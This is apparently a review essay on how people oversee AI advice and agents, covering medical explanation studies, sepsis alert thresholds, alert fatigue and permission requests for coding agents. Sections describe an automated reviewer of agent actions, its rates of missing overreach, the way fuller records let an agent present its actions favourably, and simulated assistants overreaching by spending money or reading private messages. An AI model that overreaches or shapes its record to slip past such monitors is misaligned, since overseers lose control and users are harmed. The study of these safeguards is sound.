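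Later tests with sound AI systems have also found that image explanations add little accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy significantly further, but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence.

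Written reasoning may do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

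Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. Their data support this in comparison with the list of diagnoses, but not with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed the list's first suggestion in 63 to 80 percent of cases when it was wrong. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent without it. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

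GPT-4 also gave slightly better advice when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, results were still better with the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of advice can improve diagnoses, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

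In these studies, the AI had finished its work before the doctor saw it. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that doctors saw while talking to a simulated patient. In other consultations, the software made suggestions but kept them hidden. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see its suggestion (57 percent) and 19 of the 47 where they could not (40 percent).

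Doctors and software often find the same cases difficult, so without the second figure, all 29 errors might look like automation bias. The difference of about 16 percentage points suggests the live display caused some additional errors, but it was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of skin diagnoses increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But this did not always happen, and clinicians often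 could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, so they could judge a system fairly overall and still accept its mistake about a particular patient.

### Traces that are easier to understand

Better displays can improve people's understanding of a trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a second AI model to divide a long reasoning text into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Users see a short summary of each phase and can click through to the original words. One version arranges the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

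Eighteen people used both visual versions of the tool and the plain text to examine a model's reasoning about a word problem, a logic puzzle and a reading question. They described the model's strategy better with either visual version, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1.0 for the plain text. They found the timeline easier to use than the text, and the blocks reduced their workload. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the visual versions.

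Some of the gains were almost automatic. Participants estimated what share of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work, and their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. But the tool displayed that share, so they only had to read it off.

The tool did not make people better at judging whether the model's answer was right. They were correct in 17 of 18 cases with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy enough for people to solve themselves, which left almost no room for improvement. A harder test might show a benefit or the same rise in unjustified confidence as in the Microsoft study.

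The second AI model can also introduce errors. If it summarises three attempts at a calculation as "checked the result", a reader may never learn that the attempts disagreed. Readers can open the original text to find out, but a tidy summary gives them less reason to.

Conklin and North propose a workspace intended to prevent this by linking each summary to the passages behind it and keeping unresolved contradictions visible. It would also label each kind of evidence separately. A model's stated reason describes an approach, a citation identifies a source, and a successful tool call shows that an action worked. The labels would let a user see when a green tick came from the agent's own account and not from an independent test.

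Conklin and North have a prototype but no results from users yet. They plan to compare it with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning, using both right and wrong advice. They will measure how well people understand the reasoning, and separately how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Both measures are needed because earlier tools have improved one without the other. In one study they cite, highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong answers more persuasive.

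## How much to show, when and to whom

A live display can overload people by interrupting them too often or by giving them too much to read at once. Staff who get many false alerts learn that most alerts need no action, and people facing a crowded screen can miss an important detail. Designers can show less, but users may then miss an event or get less warning of it.

### Why most alerts are false

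Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate. Its early warning system has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so it flags 80 percent of the patients who will deteriorate and 10 percent of those who won't. Staff get 16 correct alerts (0.80 × 20) and 98 false ones (0.10 × 980). The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16/114, or 14 percent.

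The software is wrong about only one stable patient in ten, but there are 49 stable patients for every one who will deteriorate. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same software would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47 percent. A hospital can make alerts more believable by using them only on high-risk wards, but it then gets no warning about patients elsewhere.

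It can also raise the score at which the software sends an alert.

| | Alert at a score of 50 | Alert at a score of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 20% |
| Patients missed | 4 | 8 |
| Lead time | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The higher threshold halves the false alerts but doubles the number of missed patients. It also shortens the lead time, because a rising score takes longer to reach 70 than 50. The table assumes that a typical patient's score rises by 5 points an hour and reaches 90 when the patient deteriorates.

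Which threshold helps more patients depends on how often staff act on alerts. If they act on every alert, the lower threshold helps 16 patients and the higher one helps 12. If they act on 60 percent of alerts at the lower threshold and 90 percent at the higher one, the numbers are 9.6 and 10.8. The lower threshold helps more patients only if its response rate is more than three-quarters (12/16) of the higher threshold's. These figures assume that staff are equally likely to ignore true and false alerts, and that four hours is long enough to treat the patient.

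Another person can also check the alerts first, as nurses did with COMPOSER. If that person recognises 90 percent of the true alerts and dismisses 70 percent of the false ones, the doctor gets about 14 true alerts and 29 false ones. A third of the doctor's alerts are true, but the person checking has to review all 114 and misses about two more patients.

### Sepsis alerts in practice

Epic, a supplier of electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means the model had a 63 percent chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive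 Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic released a new version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, with areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

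| Health system | Threshold | Positive predictive value, counting each visit once | Median lead time | Alerts for each case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours | 21 |

The last column looks much worse than the positive predictive values because the software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient's score can exceed the threshold many times. In that column, a warning counts as false if sepsis develops more than 12 hours later. The thresholds also varied so much that copying another hospital's setting could produce far too many alerts or far too few.

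Even the 60 percent figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model is unreliable then if a blood count isn't available. Those patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 percent of the rest means catching only about 42 percent of all cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reported results close to those in the invented example. They studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the new model ran without showing its scores to staff. Sensitivity was 62 percent, specificity was 87.6 percent, and the median lead time was two hours. The model produced six false alerts for every true one when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 24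 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour.

Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. In the Boston data, muting made the predictions worse, reducing the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53. Muting saves staff time, but because alerts were most common in the first two hours after arrival, a false alarm then could silence a real warning later.

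### Ignoring alerts is not always fatigue

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where staff caring for inpatients got 53,106 pop-up alerts a month. They spent about 71 hours in total responding to them, or just under five seconds per alert, which is seldom long enough to reconsider a treatment. Other research it cites found that staff ignored up to 96 percent of alerts.

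These figures alone do not prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one or because they have a good reason for their decision. Many of the ignored alerts may also have been false, as with the blood pressure alarms in operating theatres. Evidence of fatigue would be clinicians responding to a smaller share of equally good alerts as the number of alerts rises.

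In a study of British hospitals, Slight and colleagues report that nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10, and felt they had become less vigilant (*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*). But the nurses with more alerts may also have had worse alerts or busier shifts.

Removing unhelpful alerts seems to have little downside. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 76 percent of doctors found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their number and 55 percent admitted to dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that doctors had not been acting on those alerts, though it doesn't show that they paid more attention to the rest.

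### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents that ask permission before each action create a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99 percent. Someone who refused 70 at random would approve only 93 percent, but would stop fewer than one dangerous request on average.

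To test how well people review requests, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Approving the request had no actual effect, but only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

That decline is better evidence of fatigue than an overall approval rate, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous request at random, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support its decision to make automated review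 the default.

Developers' own accounts are more flattering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or for extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they really do it.

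### When extra detail hides a mistake

More detail can make an error harder to find even if every detail is accurate, as it apparently did in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. A doctor who reads twelve factors behind a risk score, for example, may overlook a mistyped temperature that she would have spotted in a list of three.

Extra detail had a similar effect on the language model that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic's developers included these, the reviewer did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. The developers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favourably. But without the user's messages, the reviewer blocked things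 the user had plainly asked for. The set contained only 52 actions, and people may not respond to extra detail the way a language model does.

Long records also take time to check. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026), in *ReUseIt*, gave six people screen recordings of three failed runs by a web agent. The participants took about 15 minutes on average to find the faults and almost 16 more to write instructions for fixing them. The session allowed about half an hour for both tasks, which may have influenced these times. The participants also knew that every run had failed, whereas ordinary users would have to check the successful runs too.

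Liu and colleagues then built a tool that checks the state of the web page at key steps, so users do not have to watch the whole recording. Nine users completed more tasks and needed to give less guidance with it than with two other versions of the agent. But the tool also raised the agent's own success rate from 24.2 to 70.1 percent in a separate test, so the users' better results may have had little to do with easier checking.

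### Asking about fewer actions

One way to avoid overwhelming people with requests is to ask only about the actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

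One group approved or refused all 18 actions. Another group saw only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, because a language model had let the other eight through. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

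| | Asked about every action | Asked about flagged actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Asking only about flagged actions saved 22 seconds. Slightly more overreach got through, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, the comparison favours flagging because the model had flagged every case of overreach. In practice, a model will miss some, and the user won't be asked about those.

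Flagging did not make people stricter either. The group with flagging saw ten requests, seven of them for overreach, and approved 46 percent of those seven, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw all 18 requests. Fatigue probably had little effect, since neither group answered many requests. Some people may have welcomed the extra help. For instance, 88 percent of those asked about every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach.

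The group that set its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. The reason is unclear. The comparison was also only partly randomised, because Yan had assigned some of the rule-setting group separately to increase its size.

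Anthropic's automated reviewer shows how an imperfect model can block harmless actions and miss overreaching ones. Its fast first check blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one blocked, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raises the share of overreaching actions missed to 17 percent.

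The 17 percent figure comes from the same 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Choosing when to check

An agent can also pause at selected points in a task so the user can check its work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time lost if the agent continues after an error. The model uses the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed to confirm the work, find an error and redo the steps that follow it.

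Whether an extra check saves time depends on where the error occurs. In an invented example, an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 200 seconds on the first attempt and 180 redoing steps 2 to 10, or 380 in total. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent spends 100 seconds on the first five steps, 80 redoing steps 2 to 5 and 100 on the rest, or 280 in total. If the mistake is in step 9, the agent works for 240 seconds either way, so the extra check only adds time.

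Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5 percent. Tasks with early errors took about 29 percent less time and those with errors in the middle took 2 percent less, but those with late errors took 4.5 percent longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred having the checks.

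Every run in this comparison contained an error, but on a run without one, extra checks only add time. Checks that added 10 seconds to a successful run and saved 36 on a faulty one would save time overall only if more than about 22 percent of runs went wrong (10/46). Checks intended to save time should therefore become rarer as agents become more reliable.

The model also accounts only for time, so choosing the wrong ingredient in a game counts the same as sending money to the wrong person if both take equally long to redo. A check may be worthwhile for actions the user can't reverse, even if it almost never finds a mistake.

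### Judging before seeing the answer

Another way to discourage people from simply accepting an AI's answer is to make them give their own first. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that force people to think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people preferred less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. Users may therefore turn such a feature off if they can.

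In many experiments, people answer before seeing advice, but these experiments can't show whether answering first helps unless a comparison group sees the advice immediately.

Judging first also works poorly with alerts, because an alert reveals the software's assessment before the clinician has made their own. To get independent judgements in the hospital with 1,000 patients, staff would have to assess everyone before seeing any scores, which would take almost 17 hours at one minute per patient. Assessing only the 114 flagged patients would take less than two hours, but staff would know those patients had been flagged. The method is more practical for a single important decision, such as a diagnosis, if there is time to make it twice.

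### Redirecting each step

Sabouri and colleagues designed PISTA, a spreadsheet agent, to keep users involved throughout a task. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It then explains the step and shows the formula and cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone or try a different approach without losing the original.

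An earlier version of PISTA highlighted every changed cell, which the eight people who tested it found overwhelming. PISTA now shows the formula behind the changes instead, so the user has only one formula to check even if it fills 500 cells. The testers also complained that very small steps disrupted their work and very large ones were hard to verify, so PISTA groups minor operations together.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then completed one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and summarised them. The researchers balanced the order. Each task had five requirements and was meant to take no more than 15 minutes.

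| | Ordinary agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Words per instruction | 27.6 | 12.9 |

PISTA helped people explain what the agent had done and correct it with shorter instructions, and they felt more in control. But their spreadsheets were not clearly better. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in requirements met runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 29 points better.

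Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors that they would have missed in a final review. Several participants said so, but the number of problems found is weak support, because the researchers report no statistical test for it and PISTA itself flagged some of the problems. They also do not report how long people took, so it is unclear whether the extra involvement slowed them down. They give two different averages for the number of instructions people sent with PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent.

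Participants also said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. One said this trust made them feel less need "to be as thorough" when checking. Checking less thoroughly is risky with an agent whose users met only about half the requirements, even if some of the rest were unfinished rather than wrong.

### Detail on request

Designers can also keep a display short and let users open the details when they want them, as with CONCERN's icon. This takes users little time when nothing is wrong, but they may not look for a problem they do not already suspect.

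PISTA's usage records suggest that people can leave much of the available information unopened. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the feature for trying alternatives, but only 10 used the explanations and 6 used the feature that showed the underlying formulas. The 10 who didn't use that last feature could therefore have missed an error that was visible only in a formula. Nobody in the study had a version that always showed everything, so we can't tell from it whether they would have noticed more that way or just ignored the additional information.
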